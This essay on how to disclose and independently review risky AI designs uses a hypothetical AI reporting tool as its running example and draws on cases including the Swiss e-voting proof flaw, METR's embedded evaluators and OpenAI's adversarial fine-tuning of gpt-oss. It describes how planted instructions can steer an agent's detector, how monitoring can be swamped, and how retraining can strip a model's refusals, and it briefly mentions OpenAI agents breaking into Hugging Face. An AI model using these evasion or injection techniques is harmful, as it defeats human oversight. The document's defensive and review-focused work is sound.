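There are several levels of disclosure between saying nothing and releasing everything. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, July 2026) proposes a four-level scale for researchers who claim that an AI system is safe and need to let others check the claim. It is one author's proposal and does not bind any journal or company, but it adapts easily to a design.

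| Level | What researchers release | What this could mean for the reporting tool |
|---|---|---|
| L0: public | Code, data, tests and overall results | The design, the code, the detector and its test sessions |
| L1: public with redactions | The same, without dangerous prompts, model weights or attack details, and with the reasons on record | The design, without today's thresholds or the forged files that fooled the detector |
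| L2: controlled access | The sensitive material, to vetted outsiders on agreed terms | Code and test sessions, for reviewers only |
| L3: delayed release | The existence of a restriction and the reason for it now, and the material once the risk has fallen | A notice that the code exists and what has to happen before anyone else gets it |

The levels cover different decisions, although Navaie calls them a ladder: L1 covers which parts to leave out, L2 who may see them, and L3 when everyone else may. A developer can use all of them together, and for the reporting tool she probably should, by publishing a redacted design, showing the code to reviewers and setting a date for reconsidering the rest. Controlled access has already been used for some hard cases, including the details of a DNA-screening flaw whose existence researchers made public in 2025 and the AI model that Anthropic lent to selected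 defenders in Project Glasswing.

Every level of the ladder involves some disclosure. Even at L3, the researcher says what she is withholding and why. Navaie aims to separate evidence from capability, following the drug industry, where companies keep their manufacturing routes private but publish trial protocols and data on side effects. The reporting tool's developer can likewise publish its error rates, how she measured them and which attacks reviewers tried, without giving anyone a working program.

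A rule that lets researchers withhold dangerous information can also be used to hide embarrassing results, because they are easy to describe as dangerous. Navaie would therefore have a committee make the decision, rather than the researcher alone. The committee has at least three members, including the lead researcher, an independent safety reviewer and an outside expert in the subject. For each restriction, they record on a form who could misuse the material and how, how likely and how harmful that would be, whether a partial release would reduce the danger, which level applies, and when they will review the decision. Leaving out any of these is a reason to refuse the restriction. The members sign a public entry describing the kind of material they withheld. Anyone can challenge it, and at least half of the people who hear the challenge must be new.

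The form is quick to fill in for the tool's thresholds. A poisoner could use them to stay just below the limit. This is fairly likely, because reading a number takes no skill, and the harm is a missed report. Publishing a range instead of a value would remove most of the danger. The public gets level L1 and reviewers get L2, and the committee will review this when the developer next changes the values. A developer who wanted to hide the tool's false-report rate couldn't fill in even the first line of the form, because knowing that the detector wrongly flags one innocent session in a thousand doesn't help anyone plan a poisoning.

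Navaie tested part of the wider scheme, a scoring system for research papers, on eight papers and found that scorers mostly agreed. Nobody has yet shown that the ladder or the committee leads to better decisions. Three people and a form may also be a lot to ask of a volunteer. She could still write down the five answers and ask one person with no stake in the project to sign them.

### Publishing the defence and withholding the attack

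When one part of a system mainly protects people and another mainly endangers them, the developer can publish more of one than the other. For *Whetstones*, Luo (2026) built both adaptive malware and a program that detects it. Luo's policy is to publish the whole detector, including its training procedure and the tools for running it, but to describe the malware only in outline, with statistics about its behaviour. Luo argues that knowing how the detector works helps an attacker little, because malware can escape it only by behaving like ordinary software in many respects at once. The malware's techniques, however, would be easy for others to reuse.

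Luo also plans a safer version of the program that generates the malware. It will leave out the dangerous parts, so no one can restore them by changing a setting. Luo lists this version among the paper's deliverables in one place but describes it as still in preparation in another. Leaving a part out is safer than switching it off, but how much safer depends on how hard the part is to write. If the developer of the reporting tool published everything except the lines that send the e-mail, a beginner could write those lines in a few minutes.

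Withholding the malware also makes the defence harder to judge. Luo reports that the detector caught the adaptive malware 93% of the time, but readers cannot repeat the test without the malware. Luo partly addresses this by running commercial security products against the same malware, which shows that it was not easy to detect, and by testing the detector on public data, where it did less well on average. Researchers who withhold an attack need to provide outside evidence of this kind or let a few trusted people run the attack.

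SecureDNA, a non-profit service that screens orders for synthetic DNA, publishes its method but keeps its list of hazardous sequences secret. Its developers have described in papers how the service compares short pieces of each order with pieces of known hazards and with variants that would probably still work. Cryptography hides the order from the service and the list from the customer. The list needs protecting because it would reveal which sequences experts worry about most, possibly including some that few people know to be dangerous.

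This is close to what Kerckhoffs had in mind, since the only secret is a list that the developers can update while everyone examines the rest. But a cryptographer can choose a good key at random, whereas a list can have gaps, and critics can't point them out without reading it. Somebody therefore has to check the list under controlled access. Hiding it is also imperfect protection, because anyone who can submit orders learns a little from each refusal.

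The developer of the reporting tool can borrow from both. She would publish how the tool weighs evidence, who checks a report and what the report contains. She would withhold the real sessions in her test set, which contain private details and examples of actual misuse, and the specific forgeries that have beaten the detector. The public design should still describe the kind of forgery and the rule that defeats it. An attacker learns almost nothing from the rule "The tool must never treat a file that outsiders can edit as sufficient evidence", but a programmer who has not read it may never think of it.

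Deciding what to publish is harder when the finding is itself dangerous. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) wanted to convince other researchers that a new kind of self-spreading malware was possible, but without helping anyone make it. They described the risks before the introduction. They left out parts of the worm's design and the tools it used, after considering whether other researchers could still understand the threat without each detail. They also decided against improvements that would have made the worm harder to detect and were not strictly needed to prove the point.

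Guan and colleagues sought advice from several offices of their university and told Canadian government bodies about the threat before the paper came out. They promised to publish the test environment, so that others can test defences, and to document how they contained the experiments. The team is keeping the code, and the university is setting up a process for vetted researchers to request it.

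These careful choices resemble the H5N1 board's first recommendations, and there was at least a plan for a channel to share the missing parts. But when the preprint appeared, the channel did not yet exist and peer review was still under way, so for a time outsiders had to take much of the evidence on trust. The team also could not redact the main claim. Anyone who reads the abstract knows that the design can work, and some readers will find that more useful than the details.

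### What researchers do in practice

Few researchers take this much trouble. In *Recognition Without Mitigation* (2026), Happe and Cito examined 54 papers in which researchers had built AI agents that break into computer systems, usually to test security. In 21 cases the researchers had published their code, and in another six they had printed the prompts that drive the attack, so half of the papers gave attackers something they could use directly. In four cases they withheld the code for security reasons or gave it only to selected people. In the other 23 they did not say whether it was available.

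Misuse was acknowledged as a possibility in 31 papers, but only eight reported a concrete step to prevent it, while 91% of all the papers described how the researchers had protected their own laboratory. Among the 27 papers that released neither code nor prompts, withholding was the only concrete precaution that Happe and Cito found. Papers that released code or prompts were more likely to mention misuse (19 papers against 12) and to offer defenders at least general advice (11 against 7). With so few papers, the difference in advice could easily be chance, but the figures are not evidence that researchers who keep their code private have thought harder about the danger.

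Happe and Cito could count only what the papers reported, and some authors may have taken precautions they didn't mention. One of the two classified the papers, using two AI models as a check, and both researchers reviewed the disagreements. Perhaps most worryingly, only two of the 54 papers said that better AI models would make the published tool more dangerous. Better models would also make a published design more dangerous. A description that takes a skilled programmer a month to implement today may take an AI system an hour in two years, when the description will still be online.

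By 2026, six leading security conferences could reject a paper over its handling of ethics. Their requirements vary widely, and two of them state theirs in a sentence or two. Only USENIX Security requires all authors to say how they have reduced harm or which risks remain. Happe and Cito expect that authors will be able to satisfy most of the rules by writing about risks without reducing any, and they want conferences to ask directly about code release and about help for defenders.

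Navaie found a similar habit in a small pilot study of AI safety papers. Nine of the ten papers discussed their limits or remaining risks, but none cited an independent test of its main claim. The result is only suggestive, because the sample was very small and one person did the scoring. But it fits the larger survey, since authors in both seem more willing to describe a danger than to address it.

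### A design that is easy to copy and silent on hard cases

The worst design to publish is one that explains the normal case clearly but omits the difficult ones. A reader can build from it, and she will fill the gaps with whatever is simplest. The result is a naive implementation based on a respectable source, and its builder may believe she has followed expert advice.

Such a design can do more harm than publishing nothing. Suppose ten groups would build a reporting tool without any help, and nine of the tools would be naive. If a developer publishes a short, attractive design that doesn't mention planted evidence or false reports, and it doubles the number of builders without changing the proportion of naive tools, there will be 18 naive tools. If she instead publishes a thorough design, and only 30% of the 20 builders ignore the safeguards, there will be six. These numbers are invented,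 but they illustrate a general condition: a design that doubles the number of builders reduces the harm only if it cuts the share of naive tools by more than half.

A thorough design is also closer to a specification, so it makes building easier. That would be a decisive objection to publishing one for the flu virus, but it is a weak objection for the reporting tool, because the naive version is easy to write anyway and the extra detail mostly helps people who want to write a better one.

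Much of what a typical design leaves out concerns its limits. Hall and colleagues observe that AI researchers have worked harder on saying what their systems guarantee than on saying what they don't. Hall and colleagues would like a threat model clear enough that anyone who thinks of a new threat can look up whether the system is meant to withstand it. For the reporting tool, this and the faults described so far lead to a fairly long list of things to publish.

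| The design must state | If it doesn't, a programmer will probably |
|---|---|
| How rare real misuse is, and what share of false reports is high enough that the tool must stop | Tune the detector to catch as much misuse as possible |
| What counts as evidence, given that outsiders can write to mailboxes and shared folders | Treat everything in a session as the user's own doing |
| Who reads each report before it goes out, how many they can read in a day, and what happens to the rest | Send reports automatically, or send the unread ones when the queue is full |
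| Which authority receives which kind of report in each country, and whether it has agreed to | Enter one police e-mail address |
| What a report contains and what the tool must remove from it | Attach the whole transcript |
| How people learn about a report on them and contest it, and how the tool corrects a false one | Leave this out |
| What the tool does when it is unsure, when part of it fails, or when the authority doesn't answer | Try again, or send the report to somebody else |
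| How an authority can tell a real report from a forged one | Use ordinary e-mail, which anyone can imitate |
| Who can switch the tool off, and who will know that they have | Give one administrator the power and keep no record |
| What the tool cannot protect against, such as a government that uses the reports to find its critics | Assume that it is safe to use anywhere |
| Which details the developer has withheld, and what a builder must not do without them | Fill the gap with a guess |

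The last row matters because a redaction can create the kind of gap that the rest of the table is meant to prevent. If the developer removes the thresholds without comment, someone will make up their own. She should say that the thresholds are missing, explain how to measure suitable ones, and tell builders not to connect the tool to a real authority until they have measured them.

A designer can look for gaps before publishing by giving the design to a programmer who had no part in it, or to an AI system that writes code, and asking for a working version on a machine with no outside connection. The design is incomplete wherever the builder has to guess. It is not ready to publish if, for example, the finished program tries to send a transcript to the police because somebody left a file in a shared folder.

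## Choosing reviewers and agreeing terms with them

A programmer who builds from the design will find where she has to guess. She probably can't say whether a police force would read the reports, or how a violent husband might use the tool against his wife. The developer needs to find people who can, and offer them terms they will accept.

### Whom to ask

Designers mostly check that a system works, so the developer needs reviewers who break such systems for a living. She also needs experts in the harm, who know what real misuse looks like and how often innocent people do something similar. She needs people the tool would be used on as well, because they know what a mistake would do to them. Twitter users with experience of mental illness saw what was wrong with Samaritans Radar within a few hours. But any of these reviewers may want the tool to exist, if only because they find the problem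 fascinating. At least one reviewer should have nothing to gain from a release and be willing to say that nobody should build the tool.

| Reviewer | What this person would probably catch in the reporting tool |
|---|---|
| A security researcher who attacks AI agents | Ways to silence the tool, such as flooding the human checker with false alarms just before a real crime |
| Someone who has handled a bank's reports of suspicious payments | Checkers who pass everything on because missing a case could cost them their jobs |
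| A toxicologist | Rules that flag routine laboratory questions and miss what a poisoner would need to ask |
| A police officer who deals with tips from the public | Reports without a name, a place or anything else that an officer can act on |
| A lawyer who works on privacy or criminal defence | Transcripts that the police may not lawfully receive or a court would refuse to hear |
| Someone whom an automated system has wrongly accused | An appeal that begins only after the person's employer has heard about the report |
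| A counsellor for victims of domestic abuse | A partner who shares the victim's account and stages a crime in it |
| A journalist from a country with a political police force | Reports that expose a confidential source |
| Someone with no stake in the release | Serious objections that the developer has met with a vague promise |

One person can fill several of these roles, and a volunteer might manage with four or five reviewers. Security researchers are the easiest to recruit, because they have their own conferences and mailing lists. People with experience of false accusations are much harder to find, so she should look for them first.

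### The Swiss voting system of 2019

Review terms can drive away the reviewers a developer most needs. In early 2019 Swiss Post, the national postal service, invited researchers to examine an internet voting system made by the Spanish company Scytl. Four cantons had used an earlier version since 2016 and were allowed to offer it to up to half of their voters. The new version was meant for all their voters, and at that scale a federal ordinance required the source code to be free and easy to obtain online. The ordinance also gave everyone the right to examine the code, run it and publish studies of it.

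Swiss Post released the code under a non-disclosure agreement. Haines, Lewis and colleagues, in *How not to prove your election outcome*, quote its main condition, which barred anyone from publishing a vulnerability until 45 days after their last communication with the owners about it. Each new exchange restarted the 45 days. A researcher who last wrote on 12 March could have published in late April, about three weeks before the national vote on 19 May. Another exchange after 4 April would have delayed publication until after the vote.

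Sarah Jamie Lewis, Olivier Pereira and Vanessa Teague would not accept the conditions. They instead downloaded an unofficial copy of the code, which was already circulating online, and asked researchers with official access to confirm that it was genuine. Their paper *Ceci n'est pas une preuve*, published on 12 March 2019, showed that the people running the system could change votes and still produce a valid-looking proof that they had not.

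An online election has to hide who voted for whom. In this system, several servers took turns to shuffle the encrypted votes and encrypt them afresh, so that nobody could match a vote to a voter. Each server also had to prove that the votes coming out were the same as those going in. The proof relied on commitments, which work like sealed envelopes: the server fixes a value without revealing it and should be unable to change it later. In simplified form, a commitment to a value a is

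C = H^r × G^a

Here H and G are public numbers, and r is a random number that hides a. In the kind of arithmetic used, anyone can raise a number to a power, but working out which power somebody used is practically impossible. The envelope stays sealed only if nobody knows how G and H are related. Someone who knows a number e for which G = H^e can later claim that the value was b, by replacing r with

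r′ = r + e × (a − b)

If e is 5 and a server commits to the value 2 with r = 10, the commitment is H^10 × H^(5×2) = H^20. The server can later claim it committed to 3 with r = 5, because H^5 × H^(5×3) is also H^20.

A server that can work out e can pass off altered votes as shuffled ones. In Scytl's code, each server made its own public numbers by raising a fixed number to randomly chosen powers. Those powers were enough to work out e, so the security of the proof depended on the server erasing them, and nobody checking the election could tell whether it had. Lewis, Pereira and Teague published a demonstration with their report in which votes for options 2, 2, 3 and 7 went in, votes for 2, 3, 3 and 7 came out, and the proof passed.

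An attacker would still have needed control of a server or its software. One version of the attack also required secret random numbers from voters' devices, and the other worked only with certain election settings. Lewis and colleagues saw no sign that the fault was deliberate and thought it was consistent with a "naive implementation" by well-meaning people who did not fully understand the method.

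The specification described the same insecure procedure, so a cryptographer could have found the flaw from the design alone. But the code let critics build forged proofs, which are harder to dismiss than a concern about a passage in the specification. The code also contained a function that generated the numbers properly, but the program did not use it for this purpose. As far as Haines and colleagues knew, none of the official audits had found the flaw. Scytl's formal security proof did not reveal it either, because the proof assumed that the shuffle was honest.

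Thomas Haines and Rolf Haenni had each found the flaw independently. Haenni's report names Swiss Post's public test in its title, so the conditions apparently did not keep every expert out. Haines then joined Lewis, Pereira and Teague, and the four described further faults, including one in the proof that the authorities had decrypted the votes correctly. In an addendum, Lewis, Pereira and Teague showed that a malicious program on a voter's own device could exploit much the same weakness. Switzerland did not use any version of the system in the May vote or in the federal elections that October.

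Swiss Post took over the software and rebuilt it. From 2021 it published the new system's documents and code without requiring a non-disclosure agreement. It also offered rewards for reporting faults on a standing basis, whereas the 2019 test had lasted four weeks. Reviewers kept finding problems. Cortier, Debant and Gaudry (2022), in *A privacy attack on the Swiss Post e-voting system*, showed that dishonest authorities could secretly learn how several voters of their choice had voted, even if as many authorities were honest as the rules required. They found this before any canton had used the new system. Three cantons first used it in June 2023. The new terms may partly explain the better timing, though by then the events of 2019 had also shown experts where to look.

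### What to agree in advance

A developer who pays no reviewers will mostly hear from people with comfortable jobs. A university researcher may review a design for free, but a shop assistant whom a fraud filter once reported to the police probably can't afford to. Payment gives reviewers a reason to please the developer. A fixed fee, due whatever the verdict, weakens that reason, while shares in the company would strengthen it. A reward for each fault gives a better motive to reviewers who attack the design, but it covers only the kinds of fault the developer has agreed to count, and it doesn't reward anyone for concluding that the tool is a bad idea. The developer could pay these reviewers by the fault and everyone else by the day.

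Confidentiality is reasonable for a fault that the developer hasn't yet fixed, and for the private sessions in her test set. The agreement should list these items, because a blanket promise would also cover the reviewer's opinion of the design. Any deadline should run from the reviewer's first report, because under the Swiss rule an exchange of letters every six weeks could have postponed publication indefinitely.

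Reviewers can also leak material by accident. According to METR's *Updates* page, attackers stole one of the organisation's keys to public AI models in 2026 and later probed its systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. The developer should therefore send each reviewer only what that person needs.

If the developer can veto reports, readers will see only the ones she likes. The developer can ask to read a draft to correct mistakes and catch dangerous details, but the reviewer should be free to publish a conclusion and to say whether the missing evidence mattered. A sentence such as "I advise against release, for a reason I cannot yet describe" gives an attacker very little information. Keeping earlier versions public also helps readers see what has changed. In May 2026 METR published both the original and the updated versions of a review of one of Anthropic's risk reports,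 with an appendix on the differences.

Testers need legal protection because good-faith testing often looks like a crime. A proper test of the reporting tool involves imitating a poisoner and planting forged evidence in another person's folder. Security researchers have had some protection for such work, along with established ways to report flaws, but AI testers have had less. Freedom to Tinker's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 1)* (2024) describes a workshop where many speakers called for "safe harbors", which are promises that good-faith testers will not face legal or technical penalties.

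The developer can put such a promise in writing. It should specify which accounts and machines the tester may attack and what she must do if she comes across a stranger's data. It should also commit the developer not to sue her or close her account, and to confirm her permission to the police if the tool reports her. But the developer can't bind a prosecutor or give permission on behalf of a company whose mail server the test passes through. A law such as the Swiss ordinance does more because it gives the right to everyone, including people the developer would never have invited.

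How much access each reviewer gets should depend on the question they have to answer. The police officer needs only the design, while the security researcher needs code and a copy of the tool that she can break. Someone judging whether the developer will keep her promises needs to talk to the staff. For its 2025 review of an Anthropic report, METR received internal documents and written answers to its questions, and interviewed key employees.

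The time reviewers have matters just as much. A METR employee needed three weeks to find several new weaknesses in part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its agents. The outside researchers who investigated how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face were on site for only six days in total, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'.

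Extra review time is often worth the delay. In the worked example, the delay from a three-month review counts as a loss of 1 unit, so two more weeks would add about 0.15. If those weeks raised the chance of catching a serious flaw from 70% to 75%, they would prevent a loss of 0.2 × 0.05 × (40 − 1) = 0.39 units, after subtracting the loss from making the repair.

Finally, the terms should name the person who will answer the findings, who must be able to change the design or stop the release. That person should promise a written answer to each finding by a set date and publish the answers alongside the findings. METR similarly published its recommendations on OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss with an account of what OpenAI did about them.

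### Evaluators inside AI companies

Since autumn 2026, some AI companies have given outsiders far more access than a visiting reviewer usually gets. In September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, promised to let evaluators work inside the company and publish their main findings without editorial control. OpenAI made a similar promise days later. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, citing people familiar with the talks, reported that as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, to protect their trade secrets. The companies and evaluators had also discussed having staff watch evaluators work and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. OpenAI said it was not asking to approve the full text of reports.

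On 15 October Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun receiving "employee-like access". It also named two other evaluators, the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models.

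According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the six evaluators as they would with a colleague. Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies, but it says it will generally try to share it when the question is important enough. The six must not share their work with the rest of METR, including researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects.

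Anthropic is developing three levels of access, which differ most in the right to publish.

| Level | What evaluators can examine | What they can publish | Evaluator named in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A narrow question | Only what Anthropic approves | SecureBio, on chemical and biological weapons |
| 2 | More information | Their findings, without approval but subject to redactions that they can publicly challenge | None |
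| 3 | Roughly what an employee can see | Much the same as level 2 | METR |

Anthropic did not state Accenture's level of access, but said that its partnerships other than the one with METR were at an early stage, with less access and narrower rights to publish. On 30 November, CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) described all three evaluators as having employee-like access. The other two may have been given more access since October, or people may be using the phrase more loosely.

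METR's first review after the announcement still followed the old rules. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) say that Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review but removed nothing. They worked only from the company's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight.

METR had much deeper access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, reports that METR spent 11 weeks on the work and concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR's best guess was that Anthropic's use of its own AI accounted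 for about 80% of the speed-up.

METR could state these conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, on the grounds that the evidence could help other developers advance faster. METR listed the kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss, and admitted that readers would have to rely on its judgement more than it would like. In the Swiss case, anyone with the code could run the forged proof and see that it passed.

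On the same day, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Under the old terms, Anthropic could have stopped METR from publishing that disagreement.

### Whether an invited reviewer can be independent

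Many people doubt that a reviewer can be independent of a company that chose her and decides what she sees and whether to invite her back. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) add financial ties, such as relying on one client's contracts, owning shares in the company or hoping for a job there. They cite the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which ignored signs of fraud at the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts and earning millions from it in consulting fees. Such incentives can matter even when nobody is corrupt, and according to Koivula and Tlaie, research on auditing finds that they systematically push findings in management's favour.

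METR avoids part of the problem. Its *Featured Research* page says that it accepts no payment for this work, though AI companies have given it access to their models and free use of them. But an evaluator's reputation may depend on that access, which a company can end. Accenture has a more obvious conflict of interest. In ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture "embedded evaluator" partnership*, Anthropic and Accenture say they expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in expanding this kind of work, so Accenture has good commercial reasons to stay on friendly terms with Anthropic.

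OpenAI's arrangements show how much of an assessment a company can control without editing the report. In November 2026 OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, objected that the company in many cases approves each member of the assessors' teams and can choose which employees they meet. Apollo will work at OpenAI for four months, but the company can withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty.

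Employees may also be afraid to talk. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported that OpenAI had dismissed three people for mishandling sensitive information, and that two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. Whoever is right, staff who think a conversation could get them fired will tell a reviewer less, which is why METR had asked developers to allow private interviews.

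Defenders of the arrangement reply that an uninvited critic would have seen almost none of this material, and that METR disagreed with its host in public. That disagreement is real evidence of independence, but it concerned a warning threshold, and METR accepted that the danger was low. A company may be less tolerant of a reviewer who says its next product is unsafe to sell.

Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but concedes the comparison is imperfect. One important difference is that a bank can't choose or dismiss its examiners. Another is scale. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", because they would spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. He still prefers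 six to none. A law could specify who appoints evaluators and what they may see, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) includes embedded evaluators among its proposed principles for legislation.

The developer of the reporting tool can't wait for a law, but she can give up some of her control over the review. She could ask a civil liberties group to choose the reviewer who has no stake in the release, and publish the terms so that readers can see what control she kept. If several companies want such a tool, they could pay for its review together, which would make the reviewer less dependent on any one of them. Koivula and Tlaie describe how more than 20 German entrepreneurs did something similar after a boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865, founding a joint association to inspect and insure boilers. The developer should also let people who reject her terms read the public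 design and write about it, because a list limited to reviewers who had signed Swiss Post's agreement would have left out Lewis and colleagues.

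## Running the review and judging when it is enough

Once reviewers have agreed to the terms, the developer must give them a version of the design that won't change while they look for flaws. If she edits the design every evening, nobody can say afterwards which version the reviewers approved.

### The procedure

She therefore starts by freezing a version. She gives one version number to everything the reviewers will see, including the design, the code, the detector and the test sessions, and changes none of it until they finish. The reporting tool can be hard to freeze. If its detector runs on an AI model that another company hosts, that company may update the model during the review, and the tool's error rates may change although nobody has touched its code. The developer should ask for a fixed version of the model, or at least repeat a few tests every day so that she notices a change.

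She then hands over the threat model, the design and a list of the failures she already knows about. The threat model has to describe attackers precisely enough for someone to imitate them. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, proposes specifying each attacker's technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Zhang wants developers to do this before they test anything, much as medical researchers register how they will analyse a trial before they see its results. One attacker on the reporting tool might be a resentful colleague with an e-mail account and a free evening, and another might be a ministry with 50 programmers and the power to make companies install the tool. A design that withstands the colleague can still fail against the ministry, so reviewers need to know which attackers the developer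 claims it can withstand.

The list of known failures saves reviewers from finding them again. The developer can leave some off the list, if she warns the reviewers, and count how many they find. If they find seven out of ten, as in the worked example, they seem to catch about 70% of flaws, though with only ten flaws the true figure could be anywhere from about 35% to 93%. The flaws she knows about are probably also easier to find than the ones she has missed.

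Reviewers first read the design and write down their objections separately, because people in a meeting tend to follow whoever speaks first. Then they run the code under controlled access. The reporting tool should run on an isolated machine with invented users, and any report addressed to the police should go to the developer's own mailbox. In this setup, reviewers can try to trigger false reports, suppress true ones and extract private data.

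After attacking the tool as the developer built it, the reviewers should build the worst version that a stranger could make from it. A stranger could, for example, delete the human check, replace the police's address with an employer's, and tell the detector to look for contact with a trade union. The reviewers should record how long these changes take and compare that with building the same version from nothing. If they need one day with the code and two without it, the release adds little to what a hostile employer could already do. Strangers can also do damage by accident. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that further training on harmless data can weaken an AI model's safeguards, so a company that retrains the published detector on its own mail should test it again.

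Throughout the review, everyone records every finding in a log: what happened, in which version, how to reproduce it, whom it could hurt and what the developer did about it. The log should include findings the developer rejects, with her reasons. It should also include failed attacks, because without them a reader can't tell a strong defence from one that nobody tested.

After the developer repairs the faults, the reviewers repeat the attacks that worked, try variations on them, and rerun some of the attacks that failed, because a repair can create a new weakness. Suppose the reviewers have shown that an attacker can overwhelm the human checker with false alarms, and the developer responds by limiting each account to five reports a day. Someone planning a real crime can now set off five false alarms first, and nothing he does for the rest of the day will be reported. The developer freezes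 the repaired tool as a new version, and old test results still count only for parts that the repair could not have affected.

### Faults on paper and faults in code

A design describes what the developer intends the program to do, so its readers can find faults in that plan. They can't see where the program departs from the plan, or where the programmer had to settle a detail the design left open.

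| Reviewers can find this on paper | They need the code to find this |
|---|---|
| A file planted by a stranger counts as evidence | The detector obeys an instruction hidden in such a file about one time in six |
| Nobody has decided what happens when the checker's queue is full | A full queue crashes the program, which sends every waiting report when it restarts |
| Reports contain medical details | Reports are clean, but a log on the same machine keeps the whole transcript |
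| An authority can't tell a real report from a forgery | Reports carry a digital signature, but an error message reveals the key that makes it |
| People can't contest a report | The appeal form rejects any name with an accent |

The bug that allowed the theft from The DAO belongs in the right-hand column, but critics could have found the flaw in the Swiss voting system in either the specification or the code.

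It makes sense to start with the design, which is easier to repair, but a design review that finds no faults doesn't cover anything in the right-hand column. When reviewers find a fault in the code, they should ask whether a better design would have prevented it. If so, the developer should correct both the design and the code. The crash in the table happened because nobody made a decision that other people who build from the published design will also have to make.

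### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

The worst version of an AI model that a stranger could make is usually a retrained one. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), people who have a model's weights can train it for harmful work, undo its safety training or remove code meant to prevent misuse. Before releasing its two open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI tried to measure how harmful such a version could be.

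OpenAI had planned to release its open-weight models in June. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, first delayed them for a reason unrelated to safety, promising "something unexpected and quite amazing", as Tech.co's *OpenAI Delays Open-Weight AI Model for 'Something Amazing'* reports. On 12 July, with the launch due the following week, he postponed it again for more safety tests and gave no new date. BGR's *OpenAI's Open ChatGPT Model Has Been Delayed Again* quotes his explanation that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back". The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025) quotes his colleague Aidan Clark as writing, "This one can't be deprecated". The models came out on 5 August, about three weeks after the launch planned for July.

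Developers of earlier open models mostly reported how often the released version refused dangerous requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) argue in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that this doesn't account for what a determined attacker would do. On one of their tests, about how to create a biological threat, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer. After OpenAI retrained it to be as dangerous as possible, it did better than the human experts, who scored about 20%.

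Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI imagined an attacker with good technical skills and millions of dollars' worth of computing, though not enough to build such a model from scratch. They played this attacker using the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, and OpenAI's training methods. They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests until it refused almost none. They then made one version for biology and another for hacking. They trained the biology version to search the web, answer specialist questions and find mistakes in laboratory procedures, including some mistakes that another AI model had inserted. They trained the hacking version on 264 puzzles from security competitions. OpenAI kept both versions private and published the method only in outline.

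Under OpenAI's policy on dangerous abilities, a model reaches the High level in biology if it gives beginners meaningful help in making known biological threats. The company had already judged its closed model o3 to be below that level, so it compared the retrained model with o3. In OpenAI's own biology tests, the retrained model beat o3 by one point on one test and did worse on the others. It was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. On four more sets of questions run by SecureBio, the two models did about equally well on average. On professional-level hacking puzzles, the retrained model scored three points below o3, and neither model could break into any of five simulated networks unaided. OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that the retrained model did not reach High in either field.

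OpenAI also asked whether gpt-oss would be more dangerous than the open models already available to download. It first compared gpt-oss with DeepSeek R1-0528. During the testing, Chinese developers released Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, which were strong enough to reduce the risk gpt-oss would add. The retrained gpt-oss still beat the other open models on most of the biology tests, but usually by a small margin. OpenAI had not retrained the other models for harm, which made them look weaker than they could be, so the comparison probably exaggerated what gpt-oss added.

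But comparing a new model with existing ones can miss risk that builds up over many releases, and better testing can't fix this. If ten developers in turn each release a model three points more dangerous than the last, the danger rises by 30 points, although no single release raises it much. Wallace and colleagues give the same warning and say developers should consider a model's total risk as well as its marginal risk.

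### What the outside experts asked for

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to criticise its method. It sent them an early draft of the paper, details of the training data and results from a retrained version of a different model, o4-mini, and its researchers answered questions for an hour. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the experts made 22 recommendations, and the company acted on 11, including nine of the 12 marked as urgent. For example, it added training on faulty laboratory procedures and wrote a new test from procedures that were not online, so the model could not have memorised the answers.

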